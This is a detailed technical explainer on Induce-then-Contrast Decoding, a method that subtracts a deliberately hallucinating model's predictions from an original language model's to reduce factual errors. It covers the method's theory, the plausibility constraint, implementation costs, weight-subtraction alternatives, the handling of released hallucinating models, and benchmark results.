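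At β = 1, the score is also a log-likelihood ratio, which is used to compare two explanations of the same data. Here the explanations are that the original model generated the token or that the hallucinating model did. If both were equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the original model generated it would be 73% for "One", 39% for "Two" and 91% for the stray token. The ratio shows which model more likely generated the token, but this is useful evidence about truth only if the two models differ mainly in how truthful they are.

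*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) shows that the log-ratio between a trained model and its starting point acts as an implicit reward, a measure of what the training encouraged. On this view, ICD's score at β = 1 is the reward for Meta's conversational training minus the reward for the false data.

### Extrapolating to a better model

Chang and colleagues offer a more ambitious explanation, that contrastive decoding estimates what a much larger model would predict. Larger models tend to be more accurate. If a token's logit is lower in a large model than in a small one, it would probably be lower still in an even larger model, and the subtraction continues that trend.

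They prove that this is exactly right under two conditions. The first is that β is greater than 1. (They write the coefficient as a temperature T, which is the same number.) The second is that each token's logit changes in a straight line with the logarithm of model size. The result then matches the predictions of a hypothetical model, apart from its sampling temperature, with this size:

size = (large^β ÷ small)^(1 ÷ (β − 1))

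For example, subtracting a model with 1 billion parameters from one with 10 billion at β = 2 imitates a model with 100 billion. At β = 3 the hypothetical model has only about 32 billion, and as β approaches 1 its size goes to infinity. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the TruthfulQA settings of β = 1 and β = 0.625.

The theorem doesn't directly cover ICD's biography experiment either, although β is 2 there. Both models have seven billion parameters, and for two models of equal size the formula returns that same size. The idea can still be adapted by replacing size with truthfulness. Moving from the hallucinating model to the original increases truthfulness, and at β = 2 ICD takes the same step again. But the second step isn't guaranteed to increase truthfulness further, and it also extends any change in style between the two models.

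Chang and colleagues warn about contrasting models with different training data. If the small model mentions Biden more often than Trump, relative to the large one, the subtraction favours Trump, even in a sentence about who was president from 2020 to 2024. In ICD, the hallucinating model is deliberately trained on data that the original wasn't. If its false answers often name a particular city, ICD will push the original away from that city, even when that city is the right answer.

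### Cancelling shared errors

In *EpiCoDe*, Tao, Hu and colleagues (2025) analyse the subtraction as a way to cancel errors. They compare each model's logits with those of an ideal model and assume that the weaker model's errors are typically *k* times as large as the stronger one's. They use the *a* form and look at two extreme cases.

If the two models make the same errors and the weaker one exaggerates them by a factor of k, subtraction removes part of the error. With β = 2 and k = 1.5, the typical error falls by half. If the errors are unrelated, they add up, and the same values of β and k make the typical error 2.5 times as large as with no contrast.

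Real models fall somewhere in between. Under the same formula and with these numbers, the subtraction reduces the typical error only if the correlation between the two sets of errors is above 0.875. This high threshold supports building the hallucinating model from one closely related to the original. Tao and colleagues likewise recommend subtracting a model that is close to the stronger one.

The analysis also suggests what the coefficient should be. If the hallucinating model makes the same errors as the original, multiplied by k, they cancel completely at β = k. For example, if it doubles the original's errors, the best β is 2. A smaller β overcorrects, so the original's most probable falsehoods end up with less probability than the ideal model would give them. This may help on TruthfulQA, where pushing false answers down too far doesn't lower the score. That could be one reason the best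 published settings for TruthfulQA use such strong contrast.

The analysis assumes that errors are random and centred on zero, but training on falsehoods pushes the hallucinating model in a particular direction. A smaller average error also doesn't guarantee a better answer, because greedy decoding depends only on which token scores highest. Still, the analysis plausibly explains why contrastive methods have mixed results. The same subtraction can remove errors or add them, depending on how closely the two models' errors match.

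## Limiting the contrast to plausible tokens

The hallucinating model gets facts wrong but still writes good English, so most of the tokens it predicts are fine. Yang and colleagues point out that penalising everything their own hallucinating model predicts also penalises the grammar and basic common sense it retains. If both models give "of" a probability of 0.95 after "the capital", "of" scores zero at β = 1, and some other token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands nearly always scores higher.

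Li and colleagues, who proposed contrastive decoding, tested subtracting a small GPT-2 model from a large one without limiting the contrast to plausible tokens. Perplexity rose from about 18 to about 200,000. MAUVE, which measures how closely generated text resembles human text on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.92 to 0.01. The text also got a perfect score for not repeating itself, as a string of random words would.

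### The rule

Their solution is the plausibility constraint, which ICD also uses. A token x stays in the running only if

p(x) ≥ α × p(top token)

Both probabilities come from the original model. Every other token gets a score of minus infinity, which softmax turns into a probability of zero. α lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value removes more tokens. The cut-off rises with the original model's confidence. With α at 0.1, the cut-off is 0.09 when the top token has a probability of 0.90, and 0.005 when the top token has a probability of 0.05 and many continuations are reasonable.

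In the Derrick Rose example, the original model assigned probabilities of 0.45 to "Two", 0.40 to "One", 0.10 to "Three" and 0.0001 to the stray token. At α = 0.1 the cut-off is 0.045, so only the stray token is removed. The right answer then ranks first at β = 1, where the stray token had ranked above it. The next table shows the effect of other thresholds.

| α | Cut-off | Tokens left | Winner at β = 1 |
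|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000045 | All four | Stray token |
| 0.1 | 0.045 | Two, One, Three | One (correct) |
| 0.3 | 0.135 | Two, One | One (correct) |
| 0.9 | 0.405 | Two | Two |

At α = 0.9 the constraint removes the right answer and ICD repeats the original model's mistake.

The constraint also fixes the "unicorn" problem. The original model gives the second half of the word a probability of 0.99, and no other token can reach a tenth of that. The second half is therefore the only candidate left and is selected whatever its score.

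The cut-off gives no such protection when the choice is less obvious. In an earlier example, the original model gave a true token a probability of 0.50 and a false one 0.30, and the subtraction wrongly ranked the false one first. Both are well above the cut-off of 0.05. Only a threshold above 0.6 of the highest probability would have excluded the false token.

### Confident errors stay

The same mechanism protects confident mistakes. If the top token has probability P, all the others share 1 − P, so the most any one of them can have is 1 − P. None can survive if

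1 − P < α × P, or equivalently P > 1 ÷ (1 + α)

At α = 0.1, if the original model gives its top token a probability above about 0.91, ICD selects that token regardless of the hallucinating model's output. This limit rises to 0.99 at α = 0.01 and falls to 0.67 at α = 0.5.

The true token also has to clear the cut-off. At α = 0.1, it needs at least a tenth of the probability that the original model gives the top-ranked false token. If the false token has a probability of 0.60 and the rest is split evenly among 20 alternatives, each gets 0.02. The cut-off is 0.06, so all 20 are removed, including the true token. A token with a probability of at least α always survives, because the cut-off is α times the top token's probability, which can't exceed 1.

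ICD corrected Vasily Chuikov's birth year from 1904 to 1900. If Zhang and colleagues used their usual biography settings for this example, the original model must have given the final digit 0 at least a tenth of the probability it gave 4. With those settings, ICD could not have corrected the year if the model had given 4 a probability of 95%, because 0 would have had at most 5%.

This limits ICD's usefulness, because confident errors are often the ones readers most need protection from. Removing the constraint wouldn't help much, because overturning such an error would still require the hallucinating model to have an extreme preference for the false token, and the stray tokens would reappear.

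### A mistake in the printed formula

In their paper, Zhang and colleagues print the constraint with raw logits instead of probabilities:

logit(x) ≥ α × (highest logit)

The sentence after the formula describes the probability version. Guo and colleagues give the logit version for DHI and also refer to logits when describing it.

The two versions can keep different tokens, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes which tokens pass the logit test. The next table shows the results of that test at α = 0.1 for three sets of logits that all give exactly the Derrick Rose probabilities.

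| Two | One | Three | Stray token | Cut-off | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.00 | 8.88 | 7.50 | 0.59 | 0.90 | Two, One, Three |
| 12.00 | 11.88 | 10.50 | 3.59 | 1.20 | All four |
| −2.00 | −2.12 | −3.50 | −10.41 | −0.20 | None |

In the last row, the cutoff is a tenth of −2, or −0.2. This is higher than the top token's score of −2, so every token is rejected. All the scores are then minus infinity, and softmax can't convert them into probabilities.

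When the top logit is large, the logit version removes too few tokens. With a top logit of 20, a token with a logit of 10 passes easily, though its probability is only about 1/22,000 of the top token's. Under the rule Guo and colleagues print, the contrast could therefore replace the top token even when the original model is highly confident. They write that the model's output is used without modification in that case, which is true of the probability version.

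A correct version for logits adds the logarithm of α instead of multiplying by α:

logit(x) ≥ (highest logit) + ln α

At α = 0.1, ln α is −2.30, so a token is kept if its logit is within 2.30 of the highest. In all three rows of the table, this removes the stray token and keeps the other three. O'Brien and Lewis apply the cutoff to logits, Sheng and colleagues apply it to log-probabilities, and Yang and colleagues apply it to probabilities, but all three versions keep the same tokens.

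The formula in the ICD paper may be only a misprint. The README for Zhang and colleagues' released code doesn't specify which version of the formula the code uses, but it has users install a bundled copy of the transformers library, which probably contains the filter. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and software, has a correct implementation in its DoLa code. It converts the logits to log-probabilities, adds ln α to the highest and removes every token below the result. Hugging Face credits the filter to the original contrastive decoding code. Anyone implementing ICD from the paper should use this version, and can test it by adding 10 to every logit and checking that the same tokens remain.

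### Why TruthfulQA runs without it

Zhang and colleagues set α to 0.1 for biographies. Li and colleagues used this value throughout and found it robust across news, Wikipedia and stories. For TruthfulQA, Zhang and colleagues set α to 0, which turns off the probability version. The only reason they give is that DoLa did the same, but there are good reasons for it.

The multiple-choice test generates no text, so the constraint isn't needed, and it could ruin the scoring. An answer's score is the sum of its tokens' scores, so a single token below the cut-off would give the whole answer minus infinity. Suppose the original model gives high probabilities to seven of the eight words in a true answer but only 0.02 to the other, where its top choice has 0.60. The cut-off there is 0.06, so the answer fails. If every reference answer to a question contains such a word, they all tie at minus infinity,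 and MC2 becomes zero divided by zero. Replacing minus infinity with a large negative number avoids this, but the ranking then depends mostly on how many words in each answer fall below the cut-off, which penalises long answers.

Switching the constraint off means that TruthfulQA tests a different method from the one used to generate text. In the multiple-choice test, the contrast can overturn an error to which the original model assigns 95% probability, but it can't do so when generating a biography at α = 0.1. Some of the TruthfulQA gain may therefore come from corrections that ICD could not make when generating text.

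### What the ablations found

Guo and colleagues tested the constraint on TruthfulQA, as part of DHI. The three scores averaged 53.2 with the constraint and 51.7 without it.

| DHI version | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the constraint | 41.9 | 72.6 | 45.0 | 53.2 |
| Without the constraint | 40.8 | 71.0 | 43.2 | 51.7 |

The MC1 difference is about nine questions. Guo and colleagues call this the largest drop from removing any component, but their table shows a larger drop, to 51.4, for the altered training loss.

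It is also unclear what they switched off. They report α = 0 for TruthfulQA, and at that setting the probability version removes nothing, so both rows should be identical. They may have used a higher threshold for this comparison, or their code may follow the printed logit rule, which at α = 0 still removes every token with a negative logit. Either way, the 1.5-point difference is weak evidence for the constraint as ICD is supposed to use it.

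O'Brien and Lewis tried the opposite, keeping the constraint and removing the contrast. They sampled answers to school-level maths problems from LLaMA-65B, with α at 0.1. The constraint alone improved single sampled answers, as expected, since it removes unlikely tokens. When they sampled many answers and took the most common one, the constraint alone made no difference, but the full method still improved the results. They conclude that most of the gain comes from the contrast. The same control would be useful for ICD when it uses sampling. It isn't needed with greedy decoding, where the constraint alone has no effect because it never removes the top token.

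They also found that the value of α matters little when the contrast is mild, which in ICD's terms means β above 2. ICD's published settings all use a β of 2 or less, so this finding doesn't cover them.

A short calculation suggests why β matters here. Take a token just above the cut-off, and suppose the two models agree on the top token. The borderline token wins only if the hallucinating model gives it less than α^(β − 1) times the probability that the original does. At α = 0.1, the results are:

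| β | Borderline token wins if the hallucinating model gives it less than |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01 times the original's probability |
| 2 | 0.1 times |
| 1 | 1 times |
| 0.625 | 2.4 times |

At β = 3, a doubtful token can win only if the two models differ extremely in its favour, so letting a few more past the constraint hardly matters. At β = 1, any difference in its favour is enough, and the constraint is the only protection against such tokens. At β = 0.625, RCD's setting on TruthfulQA, a borderline token can win even if the hallucinating model gives it twice the probability that the original does. Sheng and colleagues don't report the threshold they used.

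### Adapting to the model's uncertainty

The cut-off changes with the top token's probability, but α and β stay fixed for the whole text. Some newer methods adjust α or β at each token.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Contrastive Decoding*, vary the strength of the contrast. At every token they calculate an "energy" for each model, which they treat as a measure of confidence. Its main ingredient is the logarithm of the sum of e to the power of each logit. They add a running total of the logits of tokens already chosen, with less weight on older ones, so that earlier confidence carries over. Each model's share of the total energy then sets its weight. Converted to ICD's terms, the result is

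β = 2 × (original model's energy) ÷ (subtracted model's energy)

When the two models have equal energies, β is 2. If the original model's energy is 20 and the other model's is 16, β rises to 2.5 and the contrast weakens. Swapping the two values lowers β to 1.6 and strengthens the contrast.

Lee and colleagues tested this with pairs of models, none trained to hallucinate. In their clearest comparison, they subtracted Llama 3.2 1B from Llama 3.2 3B.

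| Method on TruthfulQA | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, no contrast | 36.76 | 55.93 | 29.09 |
| Fixed contrast | 44.36 | 63.15 | 41.01 |
| Contrast weighted by energy | 50.12 | 74.15 | 46.94 |

Gains were smaller on Llama 2. With these weights, subtracting the 7B chat model from the 13B one gave an MC1 of 37.99, only two more correct answers than the 13B model gave alone, although MC2 rose from 55.67 to 66.76.

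The energy has the same weakness as the logit version of the constraint. Adding 10 to all of the original model's logits doesn't change its probabilities but raises its energy by at least 10, which weakens the contrast for no good reason. If the logits are log-probabilities, the main component of the energy is always zero, whether the model is certain or guessing. The overall level of a trained model's logits may reflect its confidence, which could explain the good results on Llama 3.2, but the weights may need checking for each new pair of models. The published formula also has no plausibility constraint, so a program that generates text with it should add one.

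In *Top-b*, Halder and Dabre adjust the threshold instead. Their method, which is for ordinary sampling from one model, keeps tokens within a band below the top probability and uses the entropy of the model's prediction to control the band's width. They argue that fixed cut-offs are too strict when many continuations are reasonable and too loose when few are.

In ICD, this would mean a higher α when the original model is confident and a lower one when it is less confident. That should protect grammar better, but it would make confident errors even harder to correct. Correcting them would take a lower α when the model is confident, and entropy can't show whether a confident prediction is wrong. ICD would need some other signal, such as a check against a reference text.

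### Choosing the threshold

When generating text at β = 2, a threshold of α = 0.1 is a sensible starting point because it is the only value with published ICD results. A stronger contrast, such as β = 1, probably needs a higher threshold, perhaps 0.2 or 0.3, though nobody has published a comparison of α values for ICD.

When α is too low, word fragments, symbols or foreign words appear in otherwise normal sentences, often where only one continuation makes sense, and the original model gives the text a very high perplexity. A weaker contrast can also fix these problems, so it is worth trying α = 0.2 with β unchanged before adjusting both.

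When α is too high, the text reads well but is nearly identical to the original model's greedy output, errors included. The factuality score then barely changes, but a poor hallucinating model could also cause this. Counting the tokens that pass the threshold at each step helps distinguish the two causes. If only one token passes at almost every name, date and number, the threshold is preventing the contrast from changing the output. If several pass and the output still doesn't change, the hallucinating model is the more likely cause.

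The original model's known errors can be used to estimate how much a lower threshold could help. At the first token where a false answer departs from the true one, ICD can correct the error only if the true token's probability is at least α times the top token's. The share of errors that meet this condition is therefore the most that ICD could correct at those points. If the share is 40% at α = 0.1 and 43% at α = 0.01, lowering the threshold could correct few additional errors and would risk admitting stray tokens. If the share rises to 70% at 0.01, a lower threshold with a milder contrast may be worth trying.

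## Running two models at once

ICD needs predictions from both models for every token, so the two have to run side by side until the text is finished. With greedy decoding, the loop is:

```
give the prompt to both models
repeat until the text ends:
    log_p  = original model's log-probability for every token
    log_p2 = hallucinating model's log-probability for every token
    keep   = tokens where log_p >= max(log_p) + ln(alpha)
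    score  = beta * log_p - log_p2    for tokens in keep
             minus infinity           for all other tokens
    next   = token with the highest score
    append next to both models' text
```

Both models continue from the chosen token, even if the hallucinating model gave another token a higher score. If each continued from its own highest-scoring token, they would soon be predicting different sentences, and subtracting their scores would be meaningless.

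### What the loop requires

The models must share a vocabulary, because the program subtracts the two lists of log-probabilities entry by entry. Checking that the lists are equally long isn't enough. Llama 2 and the first Mistral 7B both have 32,000 tokens but number them differently, so the subtraction would run without an error but pair unrelated tokens.

The program also needs each model's token probabilities. Most commercial interfaces return probabilities for only a few top tokens, or none, and Zhang and colleagues leave models with these limits to future work. A short list might be enough for the original model, since the plausibility constraint discards improbable tokens. A short list is a bigger problem for the hallucinating model, which may give the true answer too little probability to make the list.

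The two models should also use the same prompt format. Chat models are trained with particular markers around the system prompt and the user's message. If the hallucinating model was fine-tuned with different markers, some of the contrast will reflect the markers rather than the facts. The simplest solution is to put the false data in the original model's format before fine-tuning.

Finally, each model needs its own key-value cache, which stores the attention keys and values of earlier tokens so that the model doesn't recompute them at every step. The models can't share a cache even if they differ only by a LoRA adapter, because Zhang and colleagues' adapters change the keys and values.

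### Memory

Llama2-7B has about 6.7 billion weights, which take up 13.5 GB at two bytes each. Its cache takes about 0.5 MB per token, or 2.1 GB for a full context of 4,096 tokens. A rank-8 adapter on the three attention projections takes only about 13 MB.

| Set-up | Weights (GB) | Caches (GB) | Total (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model alone | 13.5 | 2.1 | 15.6 |
| Original plus an adapter on the same weights | 13.5 | 4.3 | 17.8 |
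| Chat original plus a 1.3B hallucinating model | 16.2 | 2.9 | 19.1 |
| Chat original plus a hallucinating model built from the 7B base | 27.0 | 4.3 | 31.3 |

Zhang and colleagues' main experiments match the last row, where both sets of full weights have to be in memory, so memory use doubles. Their claim that LoRA makes the extra memory negligible is roughly true of the second row.

Training the adapter on the chat model would save 13.5 GB of memory, but it would also lose the benefit of contrasting Meta's chat and base versions. Memory is much less of a problem with a larger original model, since a 7B hallucinating model adds only about a tenth to the weights of a 70B original.

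### Speed

Published figures for ICD's speed vary widely. Zhang and colleagues write that ICD doesn't slow generation at all, because the two models can run simultaneously, but in their limitations section they write that latency increases by about 1.6 times. Sheng and colleagues measured a much larger slowdown, shown below. The last column gives the expected time if the models run in turn and each takes time proportional to its size.

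| Method | Models | Seconds | Relative time | Expected from size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 7B | 138.4 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Ordinary contrastive decoding | 13B and 7B | 357.6 | 2.58 | 2.9 |
| RCD | 7B and 7B | 384.7 | 2.78 | 2.0 |
| ICD | 7B and 7B | 402.4 | 2.91 | 2.0 |

Hardware probably explains part of the disagreement. If each model has its own GPU, the two can run in parallel, and a step takes little longer than the slower model needs. But the second GPU could have served other users. Sheng and colleagues used a single GPU, where two large models mostly have to take turns. Zhang and colleagues don't describe the set-up behind their figure of 1.6.

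Running the models one after the other would explain a slowdown by a factor of two, but not 2.91, or why the 13B and 7B pair finished sooner than two 7B models. The adapters are one possible cause. If Sheng and colleagues kept them separate from the base weights, every token required extra small multiplications in 96 matrices, which can take a GPU longer than their size suggests. Ordinary contrastive decoding has no adapters, so it avoids this extra work. Adding the adapter to the base weights before generation also removes it.

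Answer length may also affect the timings. Sheng and colleagues report total time, not time per token, so a method that writes longer answers looks slower. ICD and RCD both run two 7B models in the same way, so something other than the arithmetic must explain the difference in their times. Sheng and colleagues describe the timings as approximate trends. It is reasonable to expect two equal models on one GPU to take about twice as long as one, provided the adapter is merged.

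Decoding could be faster if the hallucinating model is an adapter on the original model's weights. A GPU serving one user spends most of its time reading weights from memory. A program can process both models' contexts as a batch of two and apply the adapter to only one, so it reads the large matrices once per token instead of twice.

### Checking several tokens at a time

Speculative decoding can recover much of the lost time without changing the method. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large models check them all in one pass. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting*, adapted this to contrastive decoding. (Liu, Sap and colleagues, who created DExperts, are a different team.)

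In the main tests, the small model drafts five tokens. The original model and the subtracted model each score all five positions, and the program calculates the contrast at each one. With greedy decoding, it accepts the draft up to the first token that doesn't have the highest contrast score, replaces that token with the one that does, and starts a new draft. This produces the same text as the slower loop.

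This made generation 1.65 to 1.95 times as fast as ordinary contrastive decoding, averaged over four tasks. If ordinary contrastive decoding takes twice as long as the original model alone, this speedup would make it nearly as fast as the original model, although speculative decoding would speed up the original model too. The tested pairs included Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with its base version, which resembles ICD's pairing.

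ICD may get a smaller speed-up because its contrast is stronger. Liu, Dong and colleagues used settings equivalent to β = 11 and β = 3, and the speed-up was smaller at β = 3, where the contrast is stronger. The small model imitates the original, so a stronger contrast leads to more of its drafts being rejected. The researchers also trained the small model to predict the contrast, but this gave no consistent benefit because its errors were usually larger than the contrast itself. The plausibility constraint is compatible with their method, though they left it out of the experiments.

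Using a smaller hallucinating model also saves time but loses some accuracy. Zhang and colleagues suggest training only an extra output layer on the original model to produce the hallucinations. That would avoid most of the second pass, but they haven't tested it.

### Subtracting the weights once

Another option is to subtract the hallucinating model's weights in advance, which leaves one ordinary model to run. A standard approximation shows why this might work. If fine-tuning changes the weights θ by a small amount Δ, then

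log p(θ + Δ) ≈ log p(θ) + Δ · g

where g is the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight on the log-probability. Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, use this approximation to relate contrastive decoding to differences in weights. Applying it to ICD's score in the a form gives

(1 + a) log p(θ) − a log p(θ + Δ) ≈ log p(θ) − a Δ · g ≈ log p(θ − aΔ)

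Contrasting the two models is therefore roughly equivalent to subtracting aΔ from the original model's weights, where a = 1/(β − 1). Setting β = 2 subtracts Δ, and β = 3 subtracts half of it. There is no equivalent for β = 1, the TruthfulQA setting. The approximation also becomes unreliable when Δ is large, as it may be between a chat model and a hallucinating model built from the base version.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, tested weight subtraction on LLaMA-7B. They trained one LoRA adapter on ordinary instructions and answers, and another on untruthful answers that ChatGPT wrote to the same instructions. Subtracting the second adapter directly from the first barely helped, and at weights above 0.6 the text became repetitive. When asked whether a tortoise or a hare is faster in real life, the model answered the tortoise and kept repeating its reasons.

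They attribute this to useful skills that the untruthful adapter also contains, such as writing coherent answers. They therefore split each row of that adapter's matrices into a part shared with the ordinary adapter and a remainder, and subtract only the remainder. For example, if an ordinary row is (1, 0) and an untruthful row is (0.6, 0.8), the shared direction lies halfway between them. The untruthful row's component along that direction is (0.8, 0.4), which leaves a remainder of (−0.2, 0.4).

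Direct subtraction gives (0.4, −0.8), which removes more than half of the ordinary row's first entry. Subtracting the remainder once gives (1.2, −0.4), and subtracting it twice gives (1.4, −0.8), which equals twice the ordinary row, minus the untruthful row. This equality holds whenever the two rows have the same length, and it is the weight-space version of ICD at β = 2. Direct subtraction doesn't correspond to ICD because it never doubles the ordinary row.

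| LLaMA-7B with adapters | MC1 | MC2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 33.3 | 52.8 |
| Direct subtraction, best weight (0.2) | 33.5 | 52.7 |
| Remainder subtracted once | 35.0 | 54.2 |
| Remainder subtracted twice | 36.0 | 55.2 |

Hu and colleagues' best MC1 gain is 2.7 points, compared with 8.7 for ICD on Llama2-7B-Chat. They didn't contrast chat and base versions, so a fairer comparison is with the 4.5 points that ICD gained from false data. The models and training data also differ, so these figures don't establish that subtracting probabilities works better.

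Daheim, Dziri and colleagues (2023) make a more controlled comparison in *Elastic Weight Removal for Faithful and Abstractive Dialogue Generation*. Their systems answer users from a supplied document, so the test measures faithfulness rather than factuality. They trained a hallucinating model and a faithful one, then combined either the weights of these models and the original or, as in DExperts, their probabilities. The table gives the percentage of replies that an automatic classifier marked as hallucinated, for models with 250 million and 780 million parameters.

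| Method | Wikipedia chat, 250M | Customer service, 250M | Wikipedia chat, 780M | Customer service, 780M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24.3 | 6.2 | 26.7 | 6.9 |
| Weights, hallucinating model only | 19.4 | 2.5 | 16.7 | 3.7 |
| Weights, both added models | 13.2 | 2.3 | 13.0 | 4.3 |
| Probabilities, both added models | 14.8 | 2.9 | 17.9 | 4.2 |

With the same two added models, combining weights did better than DExperts in three cases and almost as well in the fourth. It also needs only one model at run time instead of three. The models tested are far smaller than Llama2-7B, and a method that improves faithfulness may not improve recall of facts. Still, the results make weight subtraction worth trying before running a second model.

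The models must have a common starting point. In *CaPE*, Choubey, Fabbri and colleagues (2021) used the same kind of weight arithmetic to reduce hallucinations in news summaries without increasing generation time. They warn that combining networks trained separately from different starting points may work no better than random weights. Llama 2's chat and base versions share a starting point, but ShearedLLaMA has matrices of a different size, so its weights can't be subtracted from Llama2-7B's.

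Subtracting weights also removes the plausibility constraint, because after the merge there is no separate original model to identify plausible tokens. The only remaining protection against incoherent text is a modest subtraction coefficient.

### Training one model on the contrasted output

A third approach is to run both models once to generate a training set, then fine-tune a single model on it. Ichinose and colleagues did this to teach models to follow instructions. They generated answers to 250,333 instructions by subtracting a base model's log-probabilities from those of its chat version, with the plausibility constraint, and then trained other models on the answers.

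Llama-3.1-8B scored 48.34 on WildBench, a test based on real user requests, after training on contrasted answers from Qwen3-8B, and 43.95 after training on Qwen3-8B's ordinary answers. Contrasted answers led to better WildBench scores in all nine pairings of models. The student model can have a different vocabulary from the model that supplies the answers because it learns from finished text.

This doesn't establish that the approach would make a model more factual. Ichinose and colleagues wanted to suppress the knowledge that the chat and base models share, whereas ICD is supposed to preserve correct facts. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with true biographies is another reason for doubt, because the resulting model answered nearly every prompt. Text from ICD might cause less of this problem, since ICD declined about 64% of the biography prompts and a training set that kept those refusals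 could teach the model when not to answer.

### Handling the hallucinating model

Anyone who uses ICD ends up with a model trained to write convincing falsehoods. Zhang and colleagues have published four, based on Llama 2, Baichuan2 and Mistral, including the one for biographies. They warn that their research could give hints on how to make models fabricate information. Sheng and colleagues warn more directly that such a model could spread disinformation, and recommend using it only for research in controlled environments.

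The released models have few such controls. The card for *Untruthful-Llama2-7B* describes the model's purpose and gives a permissive MIT licence, but has no warning about misuse. The biography model is also on Featherless, a commercial hosting service. Its page there, *Untruthful-Llama2-7B-Bio Overview*, lists "controlled hallucination generation" in research as one of its uses and wrongly expands ICD as "Inducing and Correcting Delusions".

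These models probably add little danger, because they are old 7B models and a newer model with a suitable prompt could write better disinformation. Interest in them also seems low. The model card for *Untruthful-Llama2-7B-Bio* showed four downloads in a month. A hallucinating copy of a strong current model, trained on false medical or legal advice, would be more dangerous.

Releasing a hallucinating model can also expose its training data. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) describes a way to recover fine-tuning content word for word by subtracting a base model's log-probabilities from those of its fine-tuned version. If someone made the false data by changing a few facts in private medical records, the rest of each record could leak. Such a model and its adapter should both stay private, because the adapter holds everything the model learned from the records.

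Accidents inside the system are easier to overlook. If a programmer swaps the two models, the subtraction makes fabrication more likely, but the text still reads well. A fallback that returns the hallucinating model's output when the original model fails would be just as bad. It is safer to label the hallucinating model clearly, give users no direct access to it, and test the system on a few questions with known answers at each startup.

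## What the published tests found

Most of the evidence on plain ICD comes from Zhang and colleagues and from four later teams that compared it with their own methods. The table below compares ICD with greedy decoding from the same original model. Higher scores are better on every test. Zhang and colleagues ran the biography test and the TruthfulQA tests on Llama 2 and Mistral, another family of open models. Chen and colleagues ran all the tests on Llama 3, Sheng and colleagues ran FACTOR, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and Yang and colleagues ran the summarization tests.

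| Task | Test | Original model | Greedy | ICD | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring fixed answers | TruthfulQA, MC1 | Llama2-7B-Chat | 37.62 | 46.32 | +8.70 |
| | | Llama2-70B-Chat | 37.70 | 51.04 | +13.34 |
| | | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 39.09 | 58.53 | +19.44 |
| | | Llama3-8B-Instruct | 43.13 | 61.76 | +18.63 |
| Scoring fixed continuations | FACTOR Wiki | Llama2-7B-Chat | 56.96 | 57.66 | +0.70 |
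| Short factual answers | TriviaQA | Llama2-7B-Chat | 46.50 | 50.88 | +4.38 |
| | Natural Questions | Llama2-7B-Chat | 23.49 | 26.23 | +2.74 |
| Biographies | FActScore | Llama2-7B-Chat | 63.8 | 66.3 | +2.5 |
| News summaries | FactKB | Llama2-7B-Chat | 38.79 | 70.26 | +31.47 |
| Reasoning | GSM8K | Llama3-8B-Instruct | 75.78 | 77.35 | +1.57 |
| | StrategyQA | Llama3-8B-Instruct | 72.67 | 72.45 | −0.22 |

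ICD added 9 to 19 points on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, but only 1 to 4 on the other tests of factual knowledge and almost nothing on reasoning tests. It made larger gains on summaries, but other contrastive methods improved them almost as much without using a hallucinating model.

### TruthfulQA

On Llama2-7B-Chat, the MC1 gain was about 71 more correct answers out of 817. Larger original models gained more, even though the hallucinating model had only seven billion parameters. With greedy decoding, the 7B, 13B and 70B chat models all scored between 37.6 and 37.8. ICD raised the 13B model to 48.47 and the 70B model to 51.04. It also raised Baichuan2-7B-Chat, a Chinese model, from 34.93 to 45.75.

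Zhang and colleagues emphasise that ICD brings Llama2-7B-Chat level with ChatGPT and Mistral-7B-Instruct level with GPT-4. Their MC1 scores support this, at about 47 for the first pair and about 59 for the second, but they don't compare the models' written answers.

The gain can be much smaller when the original model already does well. Chen and colleagues found a gain of 19.4 points on an earlier version of a Mistral model, but 7.4 points on v0.2, which scores 55.26 with greedy decoding. With the method applied, the two versions score four points apart.

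ICD easily beats the other decoding methods on this benchmark. On Llama2-7B-Chat, DoLa lowered MC1 to 32.97 but raised MC2 from 54.60 to 60.84. Inference-time intervention (ITI), which shifts a model's internal activity in directions associated with true answers, scored 37.01 on MC1, slightly below greedy decoding. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, Chen and colleagues found that DoLa, ITI and SH2, a method that has the model reprocess tokens to which it gave low probability, all scored within 0.3 points of greedy decoding.

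At least one method outside this group scores higher: TruthX, which trains extra networks to edit the model's internal activity. *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning* (2024) reports that Llama2-7B with TruthX scores 50.67 on MC1, 70.94 on MC2 and 45.88 on MC3. ICD scores 69.08 on MC2 and 41.25 on MC3.

### Other tests of knowledge

ICD had little effect on FACTOR, where the model scores fixed texts instead of writing its own, as in the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA. Chen and colleagues tested three models on FACTOR's three parts, which use news, Wikipedia and questions from experts. The nine changes ranged from −0.04 to +3.44 points and averaged 1.5. Scoring fixed texts therefore can't by itself explain the large gains on TruthfulQA.

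Sheng and colleagues' scores for ICD also slightly overstate its performance. Each score comes from whichever of the four sets of false data worked best on that benchmark, so no single system achieved all of them. The question-answer data, which did best on TruthfulQA, put ICD below greedy decoding on all three parts of FACTOR: Wikipedia, news (64.47 against 65.05) and expert questions (65.25 against 66.10). The best data raised the expert score to 68.64, a gain of only six questions out of 236.

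The gains on TriviaQA and Natural Questions are more dependable because they appeared with all four sets of false data, and the scores differed by less than 0.7 points. Both tests ask questions such as the year of the Boxing Day tsunami, and the model has to write the answer itself. Ordinary contrastive decoding, which subtracted the 7B chat model from the 13B one, scored 47.30 on TriviaQA and 26.03 on Natural Questions. The Natural Questions score was within 0.2 points of ICD's, though ICD started from a smaller model.

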